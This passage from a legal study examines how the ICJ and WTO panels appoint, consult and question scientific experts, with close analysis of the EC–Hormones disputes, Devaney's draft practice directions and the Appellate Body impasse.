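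Uganda's fear that experts would prove the DRC's case for it was therefore largely unfounded. The DRC received $325 million, less than 3% of its claim. It benefited less from the experts than from a rule that the Court said it would apply only in exceptional cases. If the evidence leaves no doubt that a state caused substantial injury but does not allow a precise valuation, the judges may award a global sum. The rule lets the Court award compensation without reliable figures, but also lets it set aside its experts' figures without much explanation.

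### "Experts fantômes"

Long before these cases, critics suspected that the Court needed Article 50 less because it was getting technical help in private. They call these advisers *experts fantômes*, or ghost experts. The parties do not learn who the advisers are or what they tell the judges.

Yusuf told the General Assembly's committee that the so-called ghost experts were temporary officials of the Registry, the Court's administrative staff, rather than experts. He said they gave information to individual judges on request and helped to put decisions into concrete form. Since they wrote no reports, he argued, the Court had nothing to show the parties.

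This does not answer the main objection. A hydrologist who privately explains a flow model to a judge may influence the judgment as much as one who writes a report, and a mistake in the explanation is harder to catch because neither party hears it. Devaney observes that another judge, Mohamed Bennouna, also denied that these people were experts but then described them as clarifying the scientific points in dispute, which is what a Court-appointed expert does. Even Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the practice might be "pardonable" on a marginal issue. Devaney rejects that exception because the parties have no say in which issues count as marginal. He has the better argument when an adviser evaluates contested evidence, but it is less clear that a cartographer harms the parties by converting a boundary the judges have already chosen into coordinates.

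### Meeting the climate panel

On 26 November 2024, six days before hearings opened in the advisory proceedings on climate change, the Court's judges met authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, to better understand the panel's main findings. The Court announced the meeting in a press release, but held it outside the public hearings and without an Article 50 order. The participating states had no expert report to comment on and no chance to question the scientists as counsel had questioned Guha-Sapir and Urdal.

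In its opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 2025), the Court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports for the science. It noted that the participants agreed that these reports were the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. Because of that agreement, the judges did not have to choose between experts.

Several features of the IPCC make such agreement possible. Its authors assess published studies, respond to outside reviewers and state how confident they are in each main finding, but the IPCC does no research of its own. The authors work on a regular schedule rather than for a lawsuit, so no litigant chooses or pays them for its case. Governments also approve the summaries line by line, so a state can hardly dispute before the Court a sentence it has already accepted, much as a minister's admission counted against his own government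 in *Nicaragua*. The whaling commission's Scientific Committee could offer no comparable consensus because its members were divided on the programme the Court had to judge.

Approval by governments gives them a chance to soften unwelcome findings. A consensus report also addresses general questions, while most lawsuits depend on specific ones. The Court said that science can determine how much each state has contributed to global emissions, but left the link between a state's conduct and a particular harm to be established case by case. The parties to such a case could accept the IPCC's reports in full and still need experts on a particular flood or coastline.

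### When the Court should appoint its own

Yusuf gave two reasons for the Court to appoint experts even when the parties bring their own. The first was that parties used scientists as counsel, a practice he thought had ended. The second, which still applies, is that no sensible state calls an expert who is likely to damage its case. Cross-examination can expose the differences between the parties' experts, but the judges may still need help deciding between them. Yusuf thought an appointment most useful when the parties disagree about a scientific point that the Court must settle to decide the case. The source of the nonylphenols in *Pulp Mills* would have met that test.

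He also warned that judges must not outsource their decision, and that an appointment can disturb the balance between the parties because it may supply proof that one of them was supposed to provide. Uganda made the same complaint two years later. The complaint has some force when a state has failed to collect evidence that it could have obtained. It has much less when both sides have filed plenty of evidence that the judges cannot understand, since an expert then helps them see whether the claimant has proved its case.

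Cost and delay are weaker objections. The Court pays its experts from its own budget, which the General Assembly controls, and it had to submit the expense of the coastal survey for approval. The survey delayed the hearings by about six months. In the Congo case, the experts finished two months before the hearings were due to open in February 2021, and the Court then postponed the hearings to April at Uganda's request.

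Deciding without experts also has drawbacks. On the day in 2018 that it decided the maritime boundary, the Court also valued the damage Nicaragua had done to Costa Rican wetlands. It had never before awarded compensation for harm to the environment itself, and the parties proposed different methods of calculating it. The judges appointed no expert, adopted neither method in full and made an "overall assessment" instead. Devaney reports that Judge Donoghue thought the Court had designed its approach to avoid further fact-finding.

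### Two draft practice directions

Devaney proposes two practice directions. These are short instructions from the Court to states about procedure, and they are much easier to adopt than amendments to the Statute.

Under the first proposal, a state that relies on a report by an expert it appointed would have to make that expert available for questioning. The expert would supply a written summary in advance, as the Court required in the 2015 cases on the San Juan River, so that the hearing could begin with cross-examination. Experts would also have to be independent of the parties, declare any interest and take no part in drafting a party's arguments. States could still use scientists to build their case, but would have to present different ones to the judges.

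The independence rule might exclude useful witnesses. In *Whaling*, Lars Walløe was cross-examined about a high Japanese honour he had received and his long collaboration with Japanese scientists. Another expert, Nick Gales, worked for the Australian government. A strict reading of the rule could have barred both, but Walløe's concessions were valuable because he was sympathetic to Japan. Requiring experts to disclose such ties and answer questions about them would exclude less evidence.

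The second draft sets out the procedure for the Court's own experts. The Court would ask the parties whether it needed an expert and for what, and then invite comments on the names it proposed. A party could object that a candidate lacked competence, had a conflict of interest or was less suitable than someone else, but could not block an appointment. The parties would cooperate over access to sites and have the right to comment on the report and question its author. The expert's task could not include any issue that is for the judges to decide.

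That last rule would have required the Court to word its questions about "unlawfully exploited" resources and compensation "due" more carefully. The draft does not forbid undisclosed advisers, however. Devaney hopes that judges will need them less if they can keep consulting their appointed experts, perhaps even during deliberations. But the Court would have to disclose any advice given at that stage and let the parties comment. Otherwise they could not respond to it, which was the original objection to undisclosed advisers.

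As of December 2026, the Court is not known to have adopted either draft, but in the Congo case it followed most of the steps in the second. It consulted both states on the need for experts and on the candidates, appointed four experts over Uganda's objections, and let counsel question all of them. A practice direction would still help by letting states know before a case began what they were entitled to and on what grounds they could object to an expert.

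## How WTO panels choose and question experts: EC–Hormones

In 1997, WTO panels hearing a dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones were already following most of the steps in Devaney's second draft. The three panellists collected names of possible experts from outside bodies, let both sides object to them, sent written questions to five scientists and then questioned them at a meeting with the parties. They also kept a transcript, which later showed that they had misquoted one of their own experts, but the main finding survived the appeal.

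### A ban on hormones and a duty to assess the risk

The European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, restricted the use of hormones in farm animals in 1981. In 1988 it banned their use for fattening and banned imports of meat from treated animals. The dispute covered six hormones. Oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in people and cattle, while trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic and imitate the natural ones. The United States complained to the WTO in 1996, and Canada followed the same year. The same three people sat on both panels, so they handled the two cases almost as one.

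Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires a government to base a food safety measure on a risk assessment. For a contaminant, this means evaluating the potential for harm to health from its presence in food. The EC therefore needed an assessment of what the residues in treated beef might do to the people who ate it, not just evidence that oestrogens can cause cancer.

The existing assessments did not support the EC's ban. Its own scientific committees had reported on the hormones in 1982, and JECFA, an expert committee that advises two UN agencies on food additives, had done so in 1988 and 1989. The committees considered the hormones safe for fattening cattle if farmers followed good veterinary practice, but they did not assess MGA. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, had adopted standards for the other five hormones. The EC wanted a higher level of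 protection and argued that the remaining uncertainty about cancer justified the ban.

### From a list of names to a transcript

The WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997) describes how the panel chose its experts. The Codex secretariat and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) suggested names, and willing candidates sent short CVs. The parties could comment on the list and raise "compelling objections" to anyone on it. Each side could also nominate one expert, from the list or elsewhere. The panel chose two more, and added a fifth when the EC asked for a specialist in how hormones cause cancer.

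The EC had asked the panel not to appoint nationals of the parties or of the other countries taking part, members of the JECFA group behind the 1988 report, or anyone with significant ties to the companies that made the hormones. The EC got the cancer specialist it wanted, but its proposed rule on nationality had little effect on the final list.

| Expert | Post in 1997 | Country's part in the dispute |
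|---|---|---|
| François André | Hormone-testing laboratory, France | EC member |
| Dieter Arnold | Deputy director of a federal institute for consumer health and veterinary medicine, Germany | EC member |
| George Lucier | Environmental toxicologist at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, United States | Complainant |
| Jock McLean | Pro vice-chancellor for science and engineering, Swinburne University, Australia | Third party that opposed the ban |
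| Len Ritter | Head of a national network of toxicology centres, Canada | Complainant |

Both sides had expected the panel to set up an expert review group, which writes a single advisory report. The panel chose to consult the five as individuals instead, because a group would have had to reach a consensus and it wanted a range of opinions on specific questions. The EC challenged this on appeal and lost. The WTO rules that generally exclude citizens of the disputing parties from review groups did not apply to individual advisers. But a consensus report might have left out the one estimate of cancer risk that helped the EC.

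The panel drew up its questions in consultation with the parties and sent them to each expert separately. The experts also received the parties' written arguments. They answered only the questions they felt qualified to address. In the first question, the panel asked them to define "good veterinary practice" and two similar terms, and to say what would happen to residues and to health if farmers ignored such practice. The Codex secretariat also answered written questions. The parties then received all the replies.

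The parties' comments on such replies can be long and combative. When a later panel consulted scientists about the same hormones, the EC filed comments on 30 June 2006, which appear in the WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017). Even when the experts were asked only for brief definitions of the six hormones, the EC complained that one of them had taken no account of newer toxicology. The United States answered twelve days later in USTR's *U.S. Comments on the EC's Comments on the Experts' Replies* (2006). These exchanges serve some of the purposes of cross-examination and give panellists without scientific training time to see where an answer is weak.

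The joint meeting took place on 17 and 18 February 1997. The panel had set 8 February as the deadline for new scientific evidence so that the experts and both sides could read it before the meeting. The EC objected to a single meeting for both cases because it would lose the chance to present its position twice, so the panel gave it two turns to speak. Seven scientists whose opinions the EC had filed attended as members of its delegation. The WTO panel identified such scientists by name and delegation, and distinguished them from "the scientific experts advising the Panel". In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, the ICJ heard only the parties' scientists.

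The panel told its experts that it wanted to hear every view and was not looking for a consensus. But it also said that, to save time, experts who agreed with a colleague did not have to speak. This made an expert's silence hard to interpret. The panel later wrote that André had not contested what the others said about the safety of the hormones, but the EC maintained that his views supported its own scientists.

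The panel summarised the experts' written replies over about 45 pages of its report and annexed a transcript of the meeting with numbered paragraphs. Anyone who doubts a finding can look up what the expert said, which is an advantage over the ICJ's use of undisclosed advisers.

### One cancer in a million women

At the meeting, Lucier said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases, he said, were related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, meat and plants. He estimated that one case would come from eating meat that contained oestrogens given to promote growth, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

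Nobody could confirm such a figure by counting patients. If each woman independently has an 11% chance of breast cancer, the number of cases in a group of a million varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.11 × 0.89), or about 313, so one extra case would be undetectable. An estimate this small has to be based on assumptions about how risk changes with dose, and its accuracy depends on those assumptions.

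The panel dismissed Lucier's estimate as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million, "not a scientifically identified risk". It also mistakenly took his figure to cover all the oestrogens in treated meat, when he meant only the small part that farmers had added.

In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the idea that a risk has to reach a minimum size. The SPS Agreement refers to the "potential" for harm, which means that harm only has to be possible. In a footnote, the Appellate Body calculated that if Lucier was right, up to 371 of the EU's 371 million people could get cancer. That is about twice what his estimate implies, because he was speaking only of women.

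The Appellate Body nevertheless found that Lucier's opinion could not support the ban. He did not claim to have carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The reports that did examine those residues reached the opposite conclusion, and his "single divergent opinion" was not enough to overturn them. Requiring experts to have done the research themselves would be too strict as a general test, since panels choose advisers for their knowledge of a whole field, most of which other people have researched. The Appellate Body's reasoning is more persuasive as a comparison of the evidence in this case, where one scientist's estimate at a meeting contradicted several reports on the exact question.

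The EC's other evidence had a similar gap. The EC relied heavily on reviews that IARC had published in 1987 and on articles and opinions by individual scientists. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that this evidence was relevant and showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones. But it found the evidence not specific enough, because none of it examined residues in meat from cattle treated with the hormones for growth. The panel's experts had also said that JECFA took the data behind the IARC reviews into account and that the two bodies' conclusions were compatible.

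There was almost no evidence on MGA. The EC argued that studies of progesterone were relevant because MGA mimics it, and Lucier described MGA as about 30 times more potent. But no study in the case showed how closely the two were related or what MGA residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada had information on MGA but declined to provide it, saying it was confidential. The EC lost on this hormone too, because it had no risk assessment.

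The Appellate Body also said, in the best-known passage of its report, that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion or follow the majority of scientists, which may seem hard to reconcile with these findings. Governments usually act on mainstream opinion, but an equally responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources", especially if the risk is life-threatening and seems imminent. The legal test is whether the results of the assessment reasonably support the measure.

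Lucier was qualified and held a divergent view, but the EC had no assessment of the residues to support it. A government may adopt a minority view when scientists have investigated the question at hand and disagree about the answer, but it cannot rely on a scientist's disagreement alone. The Appellate Body did not say how much research a minority view needs, and left this to be decided case by case.

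Lucier spoke nine years after the EC adopted the import ban, but the timing was not the problem. The panel had required proof that EC institutions took a risk assessment into account, but the Appellate Body found no basis for this requirement in the treaty. A government can defend its measure with an assessment by another country or an international organisation. The ICJ later asked more of Japan in *Whaling*, where the government had to justify its own decision.

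### Mistakes that survived the appeal

The EC also argued that the panel had distorted the experts' evidence and so failed to assess the facts objectively. The WTO Appellate Body compared the relevant passages with the transcript and agreed that the panel had misquoted Lucier. On the misuse of hormones, the panel had written that its experts "made clear" that the potential for abuse would be comparable whether the EC banned the hormones or allowed them under conditions. The EC said that the experts had either described their answers as speculation or added strong reservations. The Appellate Body read their statements and concluded that the panel had also represented these inaccurately.

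The Appellate Body overturned nothing on these grounds, because a panel breaches its duty only through an "egregious error that calls into question the good faith of a panel", and these were ordinary mistakes. It did not decide whether the panel had understood André's evidence, observing that this would take some technical expertise.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. The Appellate Body hears appeals on law, it had not questioned the scientists itself, and a losing party could otherwise reopen every disputed sentence. But trade specialists reading toxicology are much more likely to misunderstand it honestly than to act in bad faith, and this threshold leaves honest mistakes uncorrected. It did little harm in the handling of Lucier's testimony, because the Appellate Body went back to his actual words and still found them insufficient.

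Legal errors are easier to correct on appeal. The panel had excluded the misuse of hormones from risk assessment because it did not consider misuse a scientific matter. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the treaty covers risk "in the real world where people live and work and die" and not only risk that can be measured in a laboratory. The EC still lost on misuse because it had not properly assessed that risk either.

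### Experts may not make the complainant's case

A year later, in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body limited how a panel may use even good expert advice. The United States had challenged Japan's precautions against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan wanted exporters to show that their quarantine treatment worked on each variety of a fruit. The United States thought a treatment shown to work on one variety of apple should be accepted for all apples.

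A measure violates Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement if a feasible alternative would restrict trade significantly less and still give the importing country the level of protection it wants. The United States proposed testing by product instead of by variety. The panel was not convinced that this would protect Japan. One of its experts, Patrick Ducom, had said that extending test results to all varieties was no more scientific than Japan's assertion of the opposite.

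The panel then found its own alternative in the experts' answers. Exporters could measure sorption, the amount of fumigant that each variety absorbs. The panel presumed that this met all the conditions of Article 5.6 and ruled against Japan on the point. But the United States had never argued for sorption tests, and had told the panel that it did not need to discuss their merits.

The Appellate Body reversed this finding. A complainant must first make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to create a presumption in its favour unless the other side rebuts it. A panel has wide powers to investigate and may use experts to help it understand and evaluate the evidence and arguments, "but not to make the case for a complaining party".

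Uganda later raised the same worry about the ICJ's experts in the Congo case. Under the WTO's limit, a panel may hear from its advisers that a better measure exists but be unable to use that information. The complainant can usually avoid this by adopting the experts' suggestion as its own argument. The United States could have done so when it commented on the experts' replies, but it apparently chose not to because it thought even limited sorption testing lacked scientific support.

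The same appeal shows that an expert's answer may carry little weight without an explanation. The parties had filed evidence on apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts, but Japan's requirement also applied to apricots, pears, plums and quince. The panel asked its experts whether their statements about the first four also applied to the others. One answered with an unqualified "yes" and two agreed. Nobody elaborated, and the panel decided that these answers were not sufficient evidence to extend its finding to the other four.

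The United States complained that it was being asked to prove a negative, that no study supported Japan's requirement for the four fruits. The WTO Appellate Body replied that the United States only had to raise a presumption that none did. It could have asked Japan for its reasons, put specific questions to the panel's experts or filed an opinion from its own experts, but it had submitted no evidence on the four fruits. Japan's requirement for them failed anyway, because the risk assessment Japan relied on had not discussed varietal testing.

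### Where the procedure goes wrong

The three experts who said "yes" had answered the question they were asked. If the panel had asked for studies, or for reasons to expect apricots to behave like apples, it might have received evidence it could use. The parties can suggest better questions, but each has an interest in wording that favors its case. Because experts may also skip questions outside their field, a panel can end up with one opinion on an important point without knowing whether the other experts share it.

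Keeping experts away from legal questions is also difficult. The EC insisted in 1997 that the panel should not ask them about law, trade policy or plain facts that the parties ought to prove. But "risk assessment" is both a legal term in the SPS Agreement and a term that toxicologists use. If a panel asks a toxicologist whether a document is a risk assessment, it is asking them to apply the treaty. By 2006, the US comments on the experts' replies included an argument about what was legally binding under the SPS Agreement. It is safer for the panel to ask experts what a study measured, in whom and at what doses, and then decide for itself whether that satisfies the treaty.

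The panel in *Hormones* also caused confusion by repeatedly asking whether the evidence showed an "identifiable risk", a phrase that it never defined and that does not come from the treaty. The Appellate Body could not tell whether the panel meant any detectable risk or only a risk above a certain size. Lucier's estimate would have counted under the first meaning but possibly not under the second.

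Neutral candidates are hard to find in a small field. The EC complained that the Codex secretariat had proposed too few people, although many scientists around the world worked on hormones. But the EC wanted experts with proven knowledge of hormones in animal farming, and also wanted to exclude those who had advised JECFA or had close ties to manufacturers. People with that knowledge are the most likely to have such links. The Codex secretariat was also connected to the dispute. The disputed ban departed from Codex standards, and the secretariat suggested names, answered questions and sent an adviser to the meeting. The problem returned in the second *Hormones* dispute, when the Appellate Body objected to two experts because of their work for JECFA, a ruling that Canada and the United States criticised, according to the WTO (2008).

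### Panels without a court of appeal

Panels have continued to consult scientists. Mexico first complained about Costa Rica's restrictions on fresh avocados in 2017, and a panel began considering the case in 2019. The panel adopted separate working procedures for consulting experts, which are printed in an annex to the WTO's *Costa Rica* (2022). It found that Costa Rica's risk assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis (Shields, 2022, *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*).

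In 2021 Costa Rica challenged Panama's restrictions on its strawberries, pineapples, bananas, plantains, dairy products and meat. The WTO panel report, *Panama*, also has a section on consultations with experts. Panama argued that its measures were provisional because scientific evidence was insufficient. The panel rejected this argument in December 2024 and upheld Costa Rica's claims, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024).

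Panama then gave notice of appeal on 24 January 2025 (WTO, 2025). By that time, the Appellate Body had had too few members to hear a case for five years. Under WTO rules, members cannot consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal against it is complete, so an appeal that nobody can hear can block a ruling indefinitely. A panel may therefore choose and question experts and still produce a report with no binding force.

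There is no sign that this will change soon. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again did not support the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect that the Appellate Body will not function for years.

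Some members have arranged a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals. It began in 2020 with 19 members, according to Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. By March 2026 it had 34, including the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). Costa Rica was also a member, but the United States and Panama were not, and the arrangement covers a dispute only if both sides belong to it.

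WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which was one subject of a session on 27 October 2026. If reports were final, a losing party could no longer block a ruling by appealing. But nobody would check the panel's account of its experts against the transcript, as the Appellate Body did with Lucier's estimate, or correct a legal mistake about which risks an assessment may cover.

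## Expert independence and minority science: the second Hormones dispute

In the first *Hormones* case, the Appellate Body found that a panel had misquoted its experts but let the result stand. Ten years later, it overturned another panel's main findings on the same six hormones. That panel had taken advice from two scientists who had helped produce the international safety evaluations that the EC was disputing. It had also used its experts to look for the best science, when its task was to review the science behind the EC's decision.

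### Seventeen studies and a new law

The EC lost in 1998 because none of its evidence dealt with residues in meat from treated cattle. The European Commission then commissioned and paid for 17 studies of those residues, according to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008). One of the Commission's scientific committees reviewed the results, along with other research, in three opinions between 1999 and 2002. Its main concern was oestradiol. It concluded that recent evidence suggested this hormone could both start tumours and help them grow. The committee could not estimate the size of the risk or set a safe dose for any of the six hormones.

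In September 2003 the EC changed its law to permanently ban meat from cattle treated with oestradiol for growth. It provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which lets a government act on the information it has when the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. The government must then seek more evidence and review its measure within a reasonable time.

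The United States and Canada were imposing WTO-authorised trade sanctions on the EC because of the original ban, and they kept them in place because they did not accept that the new law met the EC's obligations. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, recounts that the EC brought cases against both countries in 2004. In March 2008 the panel ruled against the EC on the science, finding that the oestradiol ban lacked a proper risk assessment and that nobody had shown the evidence on the other five hormones to be insufficient. All three parties appealed.

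### Two advisers from the committee in dispute

The EC's new assessment challenged the work of JECFA, the expert committee whose evaluations supported the safety of the hormones. The EC argued that JECFA had relied on outdated data and that its method did not suit substances that might have no safe dose. It therefore asked the panel not to consult anyone who had worked on JECFA's evaluations.

The panel had few good candidates to choose from. International bodies and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 35 sent the panel a CV and information about possible conflicts of interest. At least one party objected to all but one of the 35. Only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in risk analysis, and all six drew objections. The panel decided not to exclude JECFA's scientists, because it wanted advisers who knew JECFA's work well. It chose six experts, including Jacques Boisseau,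 a former director of the French agency for veterinary medicines, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London.

Boisseau and Boobis had both played leading parts in JECFA's work on the hormones. When JECFA re-evaluated oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone in 1999, Boisseau was its chairman and Boobis one of its two rapporteurs. Over the years Boisseau helped evaluate all six hormones, and Boobis four. The two men also wrote 104 of the 168 answers the panel received from its experts. Of the panel's 62 written questions, Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while the other four experts answered between 4 and 31 each.

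The WTO Appellate Body held that the panel should not have consulted experts who had helped write JECFA's evaluations, because the panel had asked them to evaluate the EC's risk assessment, which disputed those evaluations. It thought anyone in that position would have a "natural inclination" to compare the two assessments and to favour or defend JECFA's approach. It did not doubt the experts' competence, and it expected experts to hold strong views.

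Their answers gave some support to this. When the panel asked what evidence would show a risk, Boisseau replied that the EC would need data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not cautious enough. He was judging risk against JECFA's limits, although the EC argued that no such limit could be set. The United States asked the experts whether the evidence on the other five hormones was insufficient for a risk assessment. Boobis said that he could not speak for the EC, but that JECFA had had enough information. His answer was probably honest, but it only restated the position that the EC was contesting.

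The panel had defended its choice of experts by arguing that scientists routinely review work that contradicts their own, and that JECFA's reports express a consensus rather than one member's opinion. The Appellate Body answered that people who join a consensus tend to identify with it, and that a chairman and a rapporteur have particular influence over it. The EC argued that journals do not let scientists referee articles that attack their own theories. Some journals do invite comments from the scientists under attack, but the editor knows who they are and can allow for it, whereas the panel treated Boisseau and Boobis as neutral.

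The test of independence comes from the WTO's rules of conduct. Experts must disclose anything likely to raise "justifiable doubts" about their independence or impartiality. Disclosure does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the panel must check the facts and decide objectively whether the doubts are justified. If they are, it must not appoint the expert.

The Appellate Body rejected some of the objections under this test. The EC complained that Boisseau had told the French Senate in 1996 that the natural hormones were safe, but he had been talking about veterinary treatment. Boobis had received money from pharmaceutical companies, but the EC had no evidence linking those companies to makers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs. In his disclosure statement, Boisseau said only that, as a civil servant, he had no conflict of interest. The Appellate Body criticised this because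 it was for the panel to decide whether he had a conflict, but it accepted that his CV supplied the missing facts.

The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had violated the EC's right to a fair hearing by consulting the two experts, and so had not made the objective assessment that Article 11 requires. This alone could have invalidated the panel's findings on the hormones, since the two experts' evidence would have been hard to separate from the rest. The Appellate Body also found other errors and reversed the findings. But it did not decide whether the EC's bans were lawful, because the facts were too contested for it to finish the analysis itself. The 1998 rulings against the EC remained in force, the sanctions could continue, and the Appellate Body recommended that the parties start new proceedings without delay.

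### Does the ruling leave enough experts?

When WTO members adopted the reports in November 2008, the United States and Canada said that taking part in JECFA's meetings was hardly a reason to disqualify a scientist. According to the WTO's account of the meeting, they warned that the ruling would seriously limit the number of internationally recognised scientists available to panels. The EC welcomed the ruling because a government could now challenge the assessment behind an international standard without having the scientists who wrote that assessment advise the panel.

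The small number of qualified candidates gives the American and Canadian argument some support. According to the panel, Boisseau and Boobis were the best choices among the very few candidates with expertise in risk assessment. Without them, the panel would have had at most four such candidates, and at least one party had objected to each. The WTO Appellate Body replied that practical difficulties could not override the right to a fair hearing, but this does not help a panel that has run out of candidates.

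But the ruling excludes fewer people than its critics suggested. It concerns scientists who took a direct part in the evaluations central to the dispute and whom the panel then asked to judge a rival assessment. A toxicologist who had studied oestradiol for 20 years and held firm opinions about it could still advise a panel. The panel could also learn about JECFA's work in other ways. It had already sent JECFA written questions, though it thought the two scientists would comment more freely than JECFA's staff.

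The Appellate Body has the stronger argument about who may serve as a neutral adviser when almost everyone qualified has worked on the disputed question. Conflicts of interest are more common in a small field but no less harmful, and panellists without scientific training are badly placed to notice when an adviser is defending earlier work. The United States and Canada are right that a panel needs to hear from people who have worked on the question, since outsiders may misunderstand the evaluations. The panel can ask these insiders to explain their own work, with everyone aware of their role in it, and ask a separate adviser whether the rival assessment is sound. That adviser may have to come from a neighbouring field and may miss a flaw that a specialist would see. This risk is smaller if the panel does not need its advisers to say which assessment is right.

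### Four questions about a government's science

Under Article 5.1, the panel asks only whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the government's assessment. Judge Owada later accused the ICJ's majority of misusing this formula in *Whaling*.

The Appellate Body divided the review into steps, shown in the table for oestradiol. The EC claimed that the hormone damages DNA. If it does, even a tiny dose might start a cancer. If it causes cancer only through its normal action as a hormone, as Boobis believed, doses below some threshold should be harmless.

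| Question for the panel | Applied to the oestradiol ban |
|---|---|
| What science did the government rely on? | The studies of DNA damage cited in the EC committee's opinions |
| Does it come from a respected and qualified source, and is it legitimate science by the standards of its field? | Whether qualified toxicologists did the studies and used sound methods |
| Is the reasoning from the evidence objective and coherent? | Whether the studies can support the claim that no dose is known to be safe |
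| Do the conclusions sufficiently warrant the measure? | Whether such a risk from residues in meat can justify a complete ban |

A minority view can pass this test. In 1998 the Appellate Body had required only that such a view come from "qualified and respected sources". It now added that the work needs enough scientific and methodological rigour to count as reputable science, even if most scientists reject its conclusion. An expert who thinks a study is wrong can still say that its controls were proper and its results fairly reported.

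The panel's experts may help with all four questions, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way or reached the same result.

The panel's advisers have to be independent, but the test does not require this of the scientists behind the government's assessment. The EC had paid for the 17 studies while its ban was in force. The main safeguard comes from an earlier dispute over Japanese restrictions on apples, in which the Appellate Body said that a risk assessment must not be designed to justify a decision after the fact. This rule is hard to enforce against a government that already has a ban and commissions research because it has lost a case. The panel has to judge such research by its methods and reasoning.

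### How the panel looked for the best science

The panel cited the right legal standard but did not follow it. It said it was in no position to evaluate the scientific data, so it asked its experts to evaluate the EC's opinions and the underlying science. Its reasoning on oestradiol largely summarized their answers. When the experts disagreed, it sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the view it found most specific and best supported. The SPS Agreement required the panel to start with the EC's assessment and the studies it cited, even if the panel's approach might be a reasonable way to find out whether treated beef is safe. The WTO Appellate Body found that the panel had not discussed the studies of DNA damage.

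The panel also passed over answers that helped the EC. One expert, Cogliano, said the evidence had not demonstrated either the EC's claim that no threshold could be identified or the American and Canadian claim that there was one. He described these claims as different assumptions that each side used to interpret the evidence. This suggests that the EC's position was legitimate, which is most of what it needed to show. Another expert, Guttenplan, said the EC had done "a thorough job" of identifying potential harm and that the potential seemed reasonable, although the evidence that harm occurred was weak. The panel summarised both answers but did not explain why they failed to support the EC.

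Three of the experts, including Boisseau and Boobis, agreed at a meeting that the residues posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body replied that this was not for the panel or its experts to decide. The panel had made two mistakes that made each other worse. It tried to determine whose assessment was right, and it took much of its answer from experts who had helped write one of the assessments.

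The United States and Canada complained that the ruling loosened the rules requiring trade restrictions to have a scientific justification. They have a point, because reviewing an argument can be hard to separate from deciding whether it is correct. One study cited by the EC reported that a breakdown product of oestradiol caused mutations in the skin of mice. To review the coherence of the EC's reasoning, a panel has to consider whether this finding supports a conclusion about people who eat beef. That is also a scientific question, and the panel will need an expert's opinion on it. Guttenplan's answer could support either side, depending on how much weight a panel gives to the word "weak".

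The Appellate Body still required the EC, as it had in 1998, to evaluate the specific risk from residues in treated meat, so a respectable study of some other risk would not be enough.

### When new research unsettles an international standard

The EC had provisionally banned the other five hormones. JECFA had found enough evidence to assess them, so the EC had to explain why the evidence was now insufficient. The panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". The Appellate Body thought that this came close to demanding a scientific revolution. It held that new evidence from a qualified and respected source was enough if it cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment. Neither small advances nor the mere possibility of further research would meet this test.

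The EC relied on a 1994 study by Klein and colleagues, who had developed a test for oestradiol about 100 times more sensitive than older ones. They found much lower natural levels in children before puberty than earlier tests had. A given residue is therefore larger relative to what the child's body produces. For example, a residue of one unit would raise a natural level of ten by 10%, but would double a natural level of one.

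One expert, Sippell, called the new method a "quantum leap" and considered the available data insufficient. Another, Boobis, said that nobody had adequately validated the method, but he accepted that hormone levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had thought. The panel rejected the argument based on it because the method needed validation, as the EC's own committee had acknowledged, and because the study measured only oestradiol, which the provisional ban did not cover.

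Those were reasonable doubts. The Appellate Body said that the panel had used too high a threshold and should have explored whether the finding mattered for the other hormones, but it did not say that the study justified the ban. The EC's committee had cited uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels as a reason for setting no safe dose for any of the six hormones. JECFA's evaluations remained evidence that scientists knew enough to assess the risk, but they were not conclusive.

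### Expert judgement without reasons: Australia – Apples

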